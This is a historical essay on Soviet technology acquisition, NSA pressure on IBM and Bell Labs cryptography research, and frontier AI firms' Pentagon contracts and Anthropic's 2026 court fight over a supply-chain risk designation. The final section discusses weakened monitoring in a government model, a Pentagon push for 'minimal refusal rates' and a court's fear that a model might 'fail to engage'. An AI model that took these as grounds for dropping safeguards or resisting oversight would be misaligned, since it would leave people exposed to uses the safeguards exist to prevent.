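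Line X benefited from détente, the easing of relations with the United States in the 1970s. Its officers joined Soviet trade and scientific delegations, and on a tour of Boeing one visitor put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. The heads of the Soviet computer and electronics industry obtained visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island. Three days before they arrived, they asked to visit nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm as well. The request was legal, but it came too late for the Defense Department to object.

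American officials had no documentary proof of a coordinated programme until 1981, when Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who evaluated Directorate T's intelligence, began passing its papers to the French, who called him Farewell. He photographed about 4,000 documents, which identified more than 200 Line X officers and provided more than 100 leads on people those officers had recruited. President François Mitterrand told President Ronald Reagan about Vetrov in July 1981.

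In January 1982, Weiss suggested to the CIA's director, William Casey, that the agency use the KGB's list of requests to supply the KGB with faulty goods. According to Weiss, altered computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, and the Soviet Union never detected the operation. Because he proposed the scheme, his account of its success needs independent confirmation. The American government also warned its European allies, who expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources. The Soviet Union executed Vetrov in 1983.

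### What the American reports counted

The CIA published its findings in April 1982, and the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) reprints them. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) updates them in more detail, using internal Soviet statistics, some of which probably came from Vetrov.

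The update describes two programmes. In the first, twelve defence ministries sent requests to the Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet weapons development. The Commission set a maximum price for each item and chose who should obtain it. In one case the electronics ministry asked for a memory-chip tester made by the American firm Fairchild. Soviet agents obtained it and engineers copied its design, which saved several hundred man-years of work. The second programme bought production equipment in bulk, often illegally through traders who used front companies and false export papers.

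From 1976 to 1980 the first programme gathered more than 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 documents, but Soviet researchers used only about half of the equipment and a fifth of the documents. About 90 per cent of the documents were unclassified, although companies or export rules restricted some of them. The KGB, Soviet military intelligence and their East European partners supplied about 90 per cent of the small share that Soviet officials judged most significant. Line X was only part of this effort, and for several ministries, including the one that made radars and large computers, military intelligence met at least twice as many requests as the KGB.

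Soviet officials calculated that the programme saved about 1.4 billion roubles in research costs over those five years. Pentagon analysts thought this estimate was conservative, but acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate such savings to make their own role look more important. The figure measures what Soviet ministries would otherwise have spent on research, not the harm to the United States.

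Accounts give different success rates for the collectors, possibly because they measure success over different periods. According to Weiss, Line X met between two-thirds and three-quarters of requests, while the Office of the Secretary of Defense found that the whole programme met about a third each year. If collectors met a third of the outstanding requests every year, they would have met about 70 per cent of any year's list after three years.

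### Western machines and copied circuits

The evidence for large gains is strongest in microelectronics. To make an integrated circuit, manufacturers grow a very pure crystal and slice it into wafers, prepare masks that carry the circuit pattern, build up the circuit on the wafer layer by layer, and then package and test the chips. The CIA listed Western equipment that the Soviet bloc had obtained for each of these steps. According to the 1985 update, the bloc acquired more than 2,500 major pieces from the early 1970s to the early 1980s. In one year the Soviet Union illegally acquired 30 crystal pullers and 99 diffusion furnaces.

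Before 1980 the Soviet Union legally bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon from the West, because no export control covered it. Other purchases were fraudulent. According to *Stolen U.S. Technology Boosts Soviet Strength, Report Says*, a press account of a Senate inquiry, Soviet agents set up an American company that sent the Soviet Union $10 million worth of equipment for making microprocessors.

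The CIA estimated in 1982 that the Western equipment and know-how the Soviet Union had acquired, if combined, could meet all of its military's needs for high-quality microelectronics, or half of the country's total microelectronics needs. This estimate of capacity assumed that Soviet managers would use everything well, and the agency did not claim that Soviet factories were producing at that level.

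The machines also made it easier to copy Western circuits. Engineers can strip a chip one layer at a time, photograph each layer and reconstruct the circuit. The Soviet KR580IK80A microprocessor was a modified version of Intel's 8080A and kept part of its number. Soviet factories also copied a family of Texas Instruments logic circuits, and the copies went into missiles and other weapons from the mid-1970s. Casey wrote in the CIA's *Technology for Peace*, a 1984 magazine article, that all Soviet integrated circuits copied American designs. A year later the Pentagon claimed, more cautiously, that most of them could be traced to a Western original.

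Copying spared Soviet engineers the cost and risk of designing circuits, and it gave the military better components than it could probably have developed alone in the same time. But a copied chip design, unlike stolen AI model weights, is useless without a factory that can make the chips. Copying also cannot start until the original is available.

| Technology | First in the West | Soviet equivalent | Gap |
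|---|---|---|---|
| Working transistor | December 1947 | Early 1949 | About 1 year |
| Factory-made transistors | 1951 | 1954 | About 3 years |
| Large transistorised computer | 1958 | Late 1964 (the M-220) | About 6 years |
| Commercial supercomputer | 1976 | Not before 1985, by CIA forecast | At least 9 years |

The supercomputer forecast comes from the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology*. For microelectronics, Casey estimated that the Soviet lag had fallen from ten years in the mid-1970s to about five in 1984, while the Pentagon estimated that it had fallen from 10-12 years to 4-6. Both attributed much of the improvement to Western equipment.

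These estimates are less reliable than the dates in the table, because a lag across a whole industry depends on which products one compares, and both institutions were arguing for tighter export controls. Roald Sagdeev, a former science adviser to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, wrote in 1994 that the country had been 15 years behind in computers and microelectronics. Both views could be right if the Soviet Union came close on selected military chips but remained far behind in what its industry could make in quantity. The lag may also have grown after 1985. Pentagon analysts had predicted that it would, because copying newer chips would require tracing hundreds of thousands of connections and mastering more difficult production steps.

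### Whether secrecy would have kept the transistor from the Soviet Union

Soviet engineers learned from the papers of 1948 that a crystal could amplify a signal using two contacts placed close together. Krasilov and Madoyan could therefore start with an arrangement that Bardeen and Brattain had taken two years to reach. But Bell Labs could not have kept the principle to itself for long. Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker had consistent results from their own device in Paris by June 1948, and according to the Computer History Museum's *1948*, French manufacturers were making thousands for the telephone system by mid-1949. Secrecy at Bell Labs would probably have delayed Soviet engineers by about a year, unless France had kept its version secret too.

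The French device also shows that a capable team with pure germanium could make transistors without Bell's instructions, but the papers gave little help with making them well. Kaufman, Kesler and colleagues (2023), in *Echoes of the Past*, tried to build replicas of the first transistor for its 75th anniversary and had to rediscover how to form the contacts electrically.

Bell Labs had more to lose from releasing its manufacturing methods. The 1958 edition of its manual must have helped Soviet engineers somewhat, although some of the methods were out of date by then. Keeping the manual from the public for longer would have denied the Soviet Union useful detail about an ageing technology, but it might also have slowed smaller Western firms that had no licence.

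The Soviet Union's later purchases and thefts are further evidence that published science was not its main difficulty. It smuggled in thousands of machines, which it would not have needed if it could have learned to make chips from papers. The Office of the Secretary of Defense concluded that Soviet weaknesses lay in design, testing and engineering for mass production rather than in basic research or applied science. Even at American universities, Soviet collectors looked mainly for applied technology. The Senate inquiry reportedly found that very little technology had reached the Soviet Union through universities and scientific exchanges.

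However, NASA documents, the Soviet Union's most important unclassified source in aerospace, helped it design a space shuttle very similar to the American one. The CIA argued that unclassified papers became significant when a government collected them on a massive scale and processed them centrally. The Los Angeles Times (1985) described the dilemma that openly sharing research speeds its practical use but weakens a government's control over it.

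Soviet officials' own estimates suggest that scientific conferences, one form of open exchange, mattered much less than equipment and technical documents. They valued the information that their intelligence services had gathered at a group of conferences at roughly 100 man-years of research. Two defence ministries claimed that the whole programme saved them more than 100,000 man-years between 1976 and 1980. The gap is very large, although the estimates are rough and may cover different periods.

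Writers still disagree about why the Soviet Union fell behind and how much the West helped it. The CIA argued in 1982 that the Soviet Union could not have reached its level in microelectronics without Western technology, and Weiss, after reading Vetrov's documents, concluded that American science was supporting Soviet defence. Goodman put more weight on Soviet decisions to stay at a distance from the international computer industry. The two explanations are compatible, since a country that cut its engineers off from foreign colleagues would have had to rely more on copying. The Pentagon's 1985 update lists excessive secrecy and isolation from the West among the reasons the Soviet system needed foreign technology.

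The 1985 draft essay *Control of Soviet access to computer technology* argued that knowing a product's general principles helped a rival, but that being able to copy each new version exactly saved "enormous time and cost". This distinction fits the history of the transistor. If so, a government would gain more by controlling machines and detailed designs than by restricting scientific papers.

Openness also had benefits. By licensing and teaching other companies, Bell Labs gave the American armed services several suppliers and helped create a competitive industry, which had an overwhelming lead in computers by the mid-1960s. Nobody can say how large that lead would have been if the transistor had stayed secret, or how much of it came from openness and how much from military orders and a large home market. But secrecy would have first hurt the firms that were about to build the industry, and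 the evidence suggests it would have delayed the Soviet Union by no more than a year or two.

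## What IBM and Bell Labs withheld from their cryptography research, 1973 to 1994

In the 1970s, researchers at IBM and at Bell Labs each had a method of breaking ciphers. Both groups talked to the National Security Agency (NSA), and neither published its method afterwards. Anyone who understood such a method could use it with a computer and some intercepted messages, whereas Soviet engineers could read American papers on the transistor and still lack the factories to make good ones.

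### From Lucifer to the Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. Don Coppersmith's *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) explains that a thief who tapped the line could record the message authorising a withdrawal and resend it until the machine was empty. IBM formed a team that included Coppersmith and Horst Feistel, who had designed an earlier family of ciphers called Lucifer. The best-known version of Lucifer had a 128-bit key. IBM had been open about Lucifer, and an MIT student programmed it from the company's description in *An Enciphering Module for Multics*.

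The National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, wanted a single cipher for the government's unclassified data. It asked for proposals in May 1973, received few, and asked again in August 1974. IBM submitted a new cipher, and the Bureau relied on the NSA to help evaluate it. In 1977 the Bureau adopted the cipher as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES.

The Bureau published every step of DES, but IBM would not fully explain the design. The key had only 56 bits. The cipher also depended on eight substitution tables, called S-boxes, and outsiders did not know why IBM had chosen the numbers in them. Some suspected that the NSA had shortened the key so that it could try every key, or had put a trapdoor in the tables that only it could use.

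In its *Unclassified Summary* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design and that IBM had made all the decisions. But it also found that the agency had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient and had "indirectly assisted" in developing the S-boxes. The NSA had therefore influenced both features that worried outsiders. The study behind the summary was classified, so critics could not check its evidence.

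### How differential cryptanalysis works

DES enciphers 64 bits at a time. It splits them into two halves, m₀ and m₁, and produces new halves in 16 rounds:

mᵢ₊₁ = mᵢ₋₁ ⊕ f(kᵢ, mᵢ)

The symbol ⊕, called XOR, compares two strings of bits and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. In each round, the function f XORs the latest half with kᵢ, which is 48 bits of the key. It feeds the result to the S-boxes, each of which takes six bits and returns four, and then rearranges the output. The S-boxes are the only nonlinear part of DES, and without them an attacker could find the key with simple algebra.

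An attacker who follows one message through the rounds soon gets lost, because unknown key bits enter every S-box. Differential cryptanalysis avoids this by following the difference between two messages enciphered under the same key. If a and b are the inputs and k is the key, then

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference entering an S-box without knowing the key. He cannot be sure of the output difference, but some are much more likely than others. For one S-box, the 32 pairs of inputs with the difference 110100 produce only eight of the 16 possible output differences, and a quarter of the pairs produce 0010.

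The attacker joins likely differences from round to round into a pattern that covers most of the cipher. He then chooses a huge number of message pairs with the pattern's starting difference and has them enciphered by a machine that holds the secret key. When the two cryptograms from a pair differ as the pattern predicts, the two messages have probably followed the pattern throughout. He can then work backwards from the last round to find parts of the key.

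### The hidden rules and the short key

Coppersmith wrote that the IBM team knew this method by 1974, called it the "T attack", and designed the S-boxes to resist it. One rule allowed at most eight of the 32 pairs with a given input difference to share an output difference. Another required inputs that differed in one bit to produce outputs that differed in at least two bits. The difference would then spread to more S-boxes in the next round, and each additional S-box would make the whole pattern less likely. This spreading is a form of the diffusion that Shannon recommended in 1949.

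The team found that the attacker's best choice was a pattern that affected three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round, and it added a rule to limit that pattern. In the finished cipher, the pattern's probability for each two rounds is

7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 ≈ 1/234

The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir later used the same pattern. Their attack in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES* (1993) needs the pattern to hold six times in a row, which happens about once in 2⁴⁷ attempts. It covers the remaining rounds without lowering that probability. The attack needs about 2⁴⁷, or 140 trillion, chosen blocks of text. At a million blocks a second, the target machine would take about four and a half years to encipher them.

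The number of rounds also mattered, since differential cryptanalysis can break an eight-round version of DES with about 16,000 chosen plaintext blocks. But the S-boxes resisted the attack much better than random tables would have, according to Wikipedia's *Data Encryption Standard*.

| Attack on full DES | Text enciphered with the secret key | Attacker's own work, in DES operations |
|---|---|---|
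| Trying every key | One or two blocks | Up to 2⁵⁵ |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 2⁴⁷ blocks that the attacker chooses | 2³⁷ |
| Linear cryptanalysis | 2⁴³ blocks that he only has to know | 2³⁹ to 2⁴³ |

The table shows why the short key was the greater practical weakness. Trying every key takes far more computation than differential cryptanalysis, but an attacker can do it on his own machines with almost no text. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, and a symmetry in the cipher halves the search.

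Critics raised this problem from the start. At a workshop in August 1976, Bureau officials said that their existing machines would need 17,000 years to try every key. Most of those present thought that a special machine costing $10 million to $12 million could do it in six months to ten years. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. The Senate committee reported that the great majority of the scientists it consulted thought DES adequate for at least five to ten years. DES lasted longer than that, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000.

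Linear cryptanalysis, which the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui developed in the early 1990s, looks for simple equations relating bits of the message, the ciphertext and the key that hold slightly more or less than half the time. Coppersmith said IBM had a rule against such equations for single output bits but, as far as he remembered, none for combinations of output bits. The hidden rules therefore protected DES best against the attack the team knew about.

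Coppersmith was defending his own work when he argued that the secrecy had concealed strengths rather than weaknesses. But anyone can check the published S-boxes against the rules he listed, and Biham and Shamir's results confirm that the tables resist the attack. Both are much better evidence than the committee's 1978 assurance.

### Why IBM kept quiet

The public knew by 1978 that IBM was withholding something. Participants at a second workshop, in September 1977, complained that IBM had not shared all its design rules. The company replied that sensitive information had emerged while the NSA was testing its algorithms, and that the agency had asked IBM not to discuss it publicly.

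In 1994 Coppersmith explained why IBM had not published its design rules for DES. A careful reader could have worked out differential cryptanalysis from them, and the method worked against many other ciphers. After talking to the NSA, IBM decided that disclosure would weaken "the competitive advantage the United States enjoyed over other countries" in cryptography. The NSA presumably wanted to continue using the method against foreign ciphers, or at least to prevent other countries from learning it.

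It is less clear who discovered the method first. *Data Encryption Standard* summarises Steven Levy's account, in which IBM researchers found it in 1974 and the NSA then asked them to keep it secret. IBM's statement at the workshop could also mean that the company learned of it from the NSA. Coppersmith wrote only that his team knew it. The answer affects how free IBM was to publish, because officials had a much stronger claim to control a method they had revealed to IBM than one it had found on its own.

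Walter Tuchman, who worked on DES at IBM, told Levy that the NSA had asked the team to stamp its documents confidential. The team numbered them and locked them in safes because "they were considered U.S. government classified". He added, "They said do it. So I did it". His account suggests that the IBM team treated the request as binding, though it does not show that an official had formally classified the papers, or on what authority. IBM also had a commercial reason to cooperate, since the Bureau was relying on the NSA's judgement of the company's cipher.

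### The Bell Labs paper on the M-209

The Bell Labs case is better documented because one of the researchers, Dennis Ritchie, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described it in detail in *Dabbling in the Cryptographic World*. His two co-authors checked his account, which concerns the M-209, a portable cipher machine that the US Army had used in the Second World War and Korea. According to Crypto Museum, manufacturers built about 140,000 of them.

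The M-209 has six wheels with pins that the operator sets in or out, and a cage of sliding bars with movable lugs. For each letter, the pins and lugs determine how many bars slide, and that number determines how the machine changes the letter. The wheels have different numbers of pins, so their combined position takes a very long time to repeat. But each pin returns after a fixed number of letters, and an attacker can look for statistical traces of this repetition.

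Robert Morris, a colleague of Ritchie's, bought an M-209 around 1970 in a junk shop in lower Manhattan. He worked out how to recover its settings by hand from about 75 letters of a message and the matching cryptogram. James Reeds, who was not then at Bell Labs, had separately found a statistical method that needed only the cryptogram, which is usually all an eavesdropper has. Reeds's method found the pins, Morris helped work out how to find the lugs, and Ritchie wrote the program. The program solved about half of the messages longer than 2,000 letters and most of those above 2,500, using little more than a table of English letter frequencies. According to a quotation in a mailing-list post, *Glenn Henry's Museum*, the paper ends with the statement that a solution took about two minutes on a minicomputer.

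The internal version of the paper is dated July 1978. The three men submitted it to *Cryptologia* and, by agreement, also sent it to the NSA, asking, "should we publish this, or would you rather that we not?" Morris arranged a lunch with a man he called "a retired gentleman from Virginia", who told them that no law prevented publication. The man thought such papers were harmless, but some people at the agency thought this one could cause it real problems.

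The visitor said the agency was concerned mainly because Reeds's method also worked on commercial cipher machines that particular governments were still using, and did not much care about the M-209 itself. He suggested discretion but made no threat. He also said the NSA would not object to papers on breaking rotor machines, a different type of cipher machine. Ritchie recalled no trouble over a 1984 paper in AT&T's technical journal by Reeds and Peter Weinberger on breaking a Unix cipher of that type. Morris's M-209 method, which required knowing part of the message, appeared in *Cryptologia* in July 1978.

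The agency also offered the researchers consulting work, with clearance and access to better methods than their own. Morris saw that a researcher who accepted would be making a serious commitment about the direction of their future work.

Morris then spoke to senior managers at Bell Labs and senior officials at the NSA. Ritchie called their signals "unmistakable", though "utterly ambivalent" in anything they were willing to write or say. The authors agreed among themselves to postpone the paper, and it never appeared in the journal. Ritchie wrote that they all sensed steel beneath the agency's velvet glove, but he thought they could have published the paper "without getting into bad trouble".

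### Requests without orders

The NSA made an informal request in both cases, and neither Coppersmith nor Ritchie describes a formal order. The researchers agreed partly because they accepted that publication might do harm. When someone applied for a patent, however, the agency could seek a secrecy order. Reason's *Data Privacy* describes how Carl Nicolai and his partners applied in October 1977 for a patent on a voice scrambler for radios. In April 1978 they received a secrecy order that gave no explanation, and their attorneys traced it to the NSA. Researchers who submitted papers to journals did not face such orders, but they could not be sure what other rules applied.

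The vagueness of the law helped the NSA, because an informal request is more persuasive when the person receiving it does not know what the government could do if he refused. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, had written to a professional society for engineers warning that its members' discussions of cryptography might break export rules. The Senate committee found that he had acted on his own initiative, but it also said that vague regulations created uncertainty that was bad for research.

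The agency's requests were narrow. IBM could publish all of DES but was asked to withhold the reasoning behind it, and Bell Labs could publish work on several cipher machines but was asked to withhold one powerful method. The requests were easier to accept because they were narrow, and complying did the companies little harm.

Outsiders paid more. The table compares when the companies had each result with when anyone could read it.

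| What the company withheld | Known inside by | Public from | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years |
| IBM's full rules for the S-boxes | About 1974 | 1994 | 20 years |
| The Bell Labs paper on the M-209 | 1978 | 2015 | 37 years |

The delay in publishing differential cryptanalysis did the most harm because people were designing new ciphers without knowing about the attack. Outside researchers used early forms of it from 1988 to break versions of FEAL, a cipher designed by the Japanese telephone company NTT. Biham and Shamir later attacked Khafre and Snefru, designed by Ralph Merkle of Xerox, and even IBM's own Lucifer, so the delay left American designers exposed as well as foreign ones. DES users were protected against the attack, although they didn't know about it.

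The secrecy also made it harder to trust DES. In 1976, a Stanford group that included Whitfield Diffie worked out several of the S-box rules from the published tables, but could not know why IBM had chosen them. Suspicion of a trapdoor lasted until Biham and Shamir's work, and IBM did not explain its choices until about four years after the attack had become public.

Withholding the M-209 paper mattered less to the public, since the machine was obsolete and others eventually published attacks that needed only the ciphertext. *Ciphertext-only cryptanalysis of Hagelin M-209 pins and lugs* (2016) describes a method that works on 750 letters, compared with 2,000 to 2,500 for earlier methods, the same range as Ritchie's program. Reeds probably lost the most at the time. He had supplied the main idea and was by then an assistant professor at Berkeley, but he could not list the work as a published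 paper, although a well-regarded mathematician read it and praised his work in a letter to the university. He later joined Bell Labs.

Morris became chief scientist at the National Computer Security Center, part of the NSA. Around the time he retired, Ritchie asked him whether they should still hold the paper back, and Morris said yes. The NSA had refused a Freedom of Information Act request for it, saying it was a private paper, according to John Young (2015), in *NSA Museum Library has provided "Hagelin M-209 Cryptanalysis from Ciphertext Alone"*. In December 2015 Young posted online a copy he had obtained from the library of the NSA's museum.

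## Frontier AI companies take military and classified work, 2024 to 2026

The National Security Agency influenced IBM and Bell Labs mostly through private conversations, and the companies had to decide what to publish. Frontier AI companies deal with the Pentagon through written contracts, and their main disagreement with it has been over what the military may do with a model. OpenAI dropped rules against military work in 2024, and Google did so in 2025. Anthropic, which says it was the first of these companies on classified networks, insisted on two restrictions on military use and by the autumn of 2026 had lost nearly all its classified work for the Pentagon.

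### The first arrangements, 2024

OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed the phrase. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), Google reversed its ban on using its AI for surveillance or for technology mainly intended to injure people in 2025.

While OpenAI still banned military use of its models, Microsoft had a licence to sell them through its own cloud service, where OpenAI's policies did not apply. TechRadar reported that, according to several OpenAI employees, the Pentagon had used the models through that service. Removing the ban therefore partly brought OpenAI's rules into line with what Microsoft was already doing.

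Anthropic says it has supported American forces since June 2024. That November it announced an arrangement with Amazon's cloud division and Palantir, whose data-analysis software the armed services use widely, to let intelligence and defence agencies use its model, Claude, inside Palantir's software on Amazon's servers. In December OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, which makes drones and air-defence equipment, on AI for defending against drones. Both AI companies had chosen partners that already knew how to sell to the military. For Anthropic, this also meant that the agencies used its model through other firms.

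### A separate model for national security users

Anthropic later built Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using it in March 2025. The most detailed public description is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a later lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

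Commercial Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, which makes it refuse some requests. Monitoring software looks for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Customers also agree to a usage policy that lists what they may not do.

Claude Gov has weaker monitoring and a looser policy. Its monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score, which Anthropic cannot see, and cannot block anything. By January 2026 the policy for defence users allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Anthropic could not see how the department used the model or stop a prohibited use, so both limits depended on the department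 complying with them.

### The contracts of July 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million over two years. The companies were to build prototype AI tools for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". These were "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the ordinary federal purchasing rules. Poulson, who writes about military technology contracts, notes that the government does not have to list them on its public spending website.

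The public therefore learned most of the terms through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit by The Intercept, which obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The four agreements share a good deal of wording, and they require much more than the delivery of software. The companies must:

- give the Pentagon access to their best language models
- brief it on how their models perform and how they expect the technology to develop
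- comment on its plans for adopting AI
- take part in tabletop exercises, which are simulations of real situations
- forecast the risks of their own future models

In return, the Pentagon may give the companies test data, briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for AI. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI. Some of these exchanges take place in classified settings, so the companies learn military secrets as well as supply tools.

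Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. She had also told DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the four contracts' timetable allowed. According to the court record, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before it goes into service, and Anthropic does not supervise the tests. This partly addresses the concern about self-reporting, but not the one about time, because the record does not show how long or how demanding the tests are.

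The Pentagon later added further items to the agreements. The government redacted the descriptions of these additions, citing military secrecy and commercial confidentiality.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

Developers train AI models to refuse some requests, such as help with an attack. This training can also make a model refuse lawful military tasks, which gives armed services a reason to want fewer refusals. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that an amended version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, called for a model with "minimal refusal rates".

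OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said the document was an early draft from the department, that OpenAI had rejected the clause's wording, and that the signed contract did not contain it. But The Intercept had asked only for signed contracts, nothing in the released papers was marked as a draft, and a separate page shows that OpenAI and the government both signed a version labelled P00003 on 6 February 2026. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.

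The documents are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted the clause but weaker evidence that OpenAI accepted it, because the signature page gives a version number that two texts could have shared. Only the signed text of P00003 could settle the question.

A further amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February, covers work on classified networks. OpenAI places its own engineers with the military under this amendment, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in a region. A section called "System Oversight" is entirely blacked out. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks, so its absence is weak evidence of how those companies oversee their models.

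### The two uses Anthropic refused

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

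Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons without human control, given the consequences of a mistake, and that AI surveillance could harm Americans' privacy in ways existing law had not been written to address. Better testing might eventually remove the objection about weapons, but not the one about surveillance, which was a judgement about the law, and the department considered such judgements its own to make. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

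On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei and, according to an account that the government did not dispute, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to the wording. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

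The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began cancelling or blocking Claude within days.

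Hegseth's announcement was much broader than the formal letter that followed on 4 March. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, pointed out that the letter applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their defence contracts. The wider threat still alarmed customers, and more than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic about it. The company told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

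### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

| | Procurement law dating from 2010 (10 U.S.C. 3252) | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Also before the court | Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors | |
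| Interim ruling | 26 March: suspended the measures | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Related steps | The government's appeal against the March ruling, paused to await the D.C. Circuit | 13 October: Anthropic asks for a rehearing. 18 November: the government opposes it |

In San Francisco, Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the 2010 law, which Congress wrote to deal with adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The Pentagon justified the measures with a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced them. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. The government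 did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot reach, alter or shut down a model after delivery. To change Claude, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before using.

The government then fell back on arguing that it could not trust Anthropic, but its own conduct made this hard to believe. Hegseth had considered treating the company as essential to national defence. On 4 March, the day the designation letter arrived, Michael emailed Amodei about a contract, saying "we are very close here". In April, officials were discussing cooperation on Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier, but she objected to the penalties it had added.

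The D.C. Circuit judges saw the cause differently in April, when they refused to suspend the designation and named Anthropic's refusal as its impetus, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The war with Iran also mattered to them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military supply during a conflict.

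In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he relied on restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude, which had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. He reasoned that the Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". Katsas also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI policy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company openly building safety restrictions into its products.

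The two courts partly addressed different factual questions, so both could be right. Lin considered what Anthropic could do to a model it had already delivered, while Katsas considered what it could train into a model beforehand. But the known example of refusals only weakly supports Katsas's fear. It involved staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who in 2025 were using the commercial model, not Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied.

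Katsas also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred an overseas operation, probably the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. TheZvi wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic had no objection to that raid. According to Lin, an Anthropic executive had commented on an operation to a software vendor, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object.

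Anthropic's best argument for a rehearing is that the ruling is too broad. The 2018 law covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system, and the majority read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", whatever the supplier's motive. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the company's objection that the law would then presumptively reach "every government contractor". The objection seems right for AI, since every developer controls how it trains a model. The government replied that the case raises no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by late November.

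Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was still a risk because its terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Lin, however, found that Anthropic had given up every restriction except the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Michael may have had the company's earlier terms in mind.

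### Moving the work to other companies

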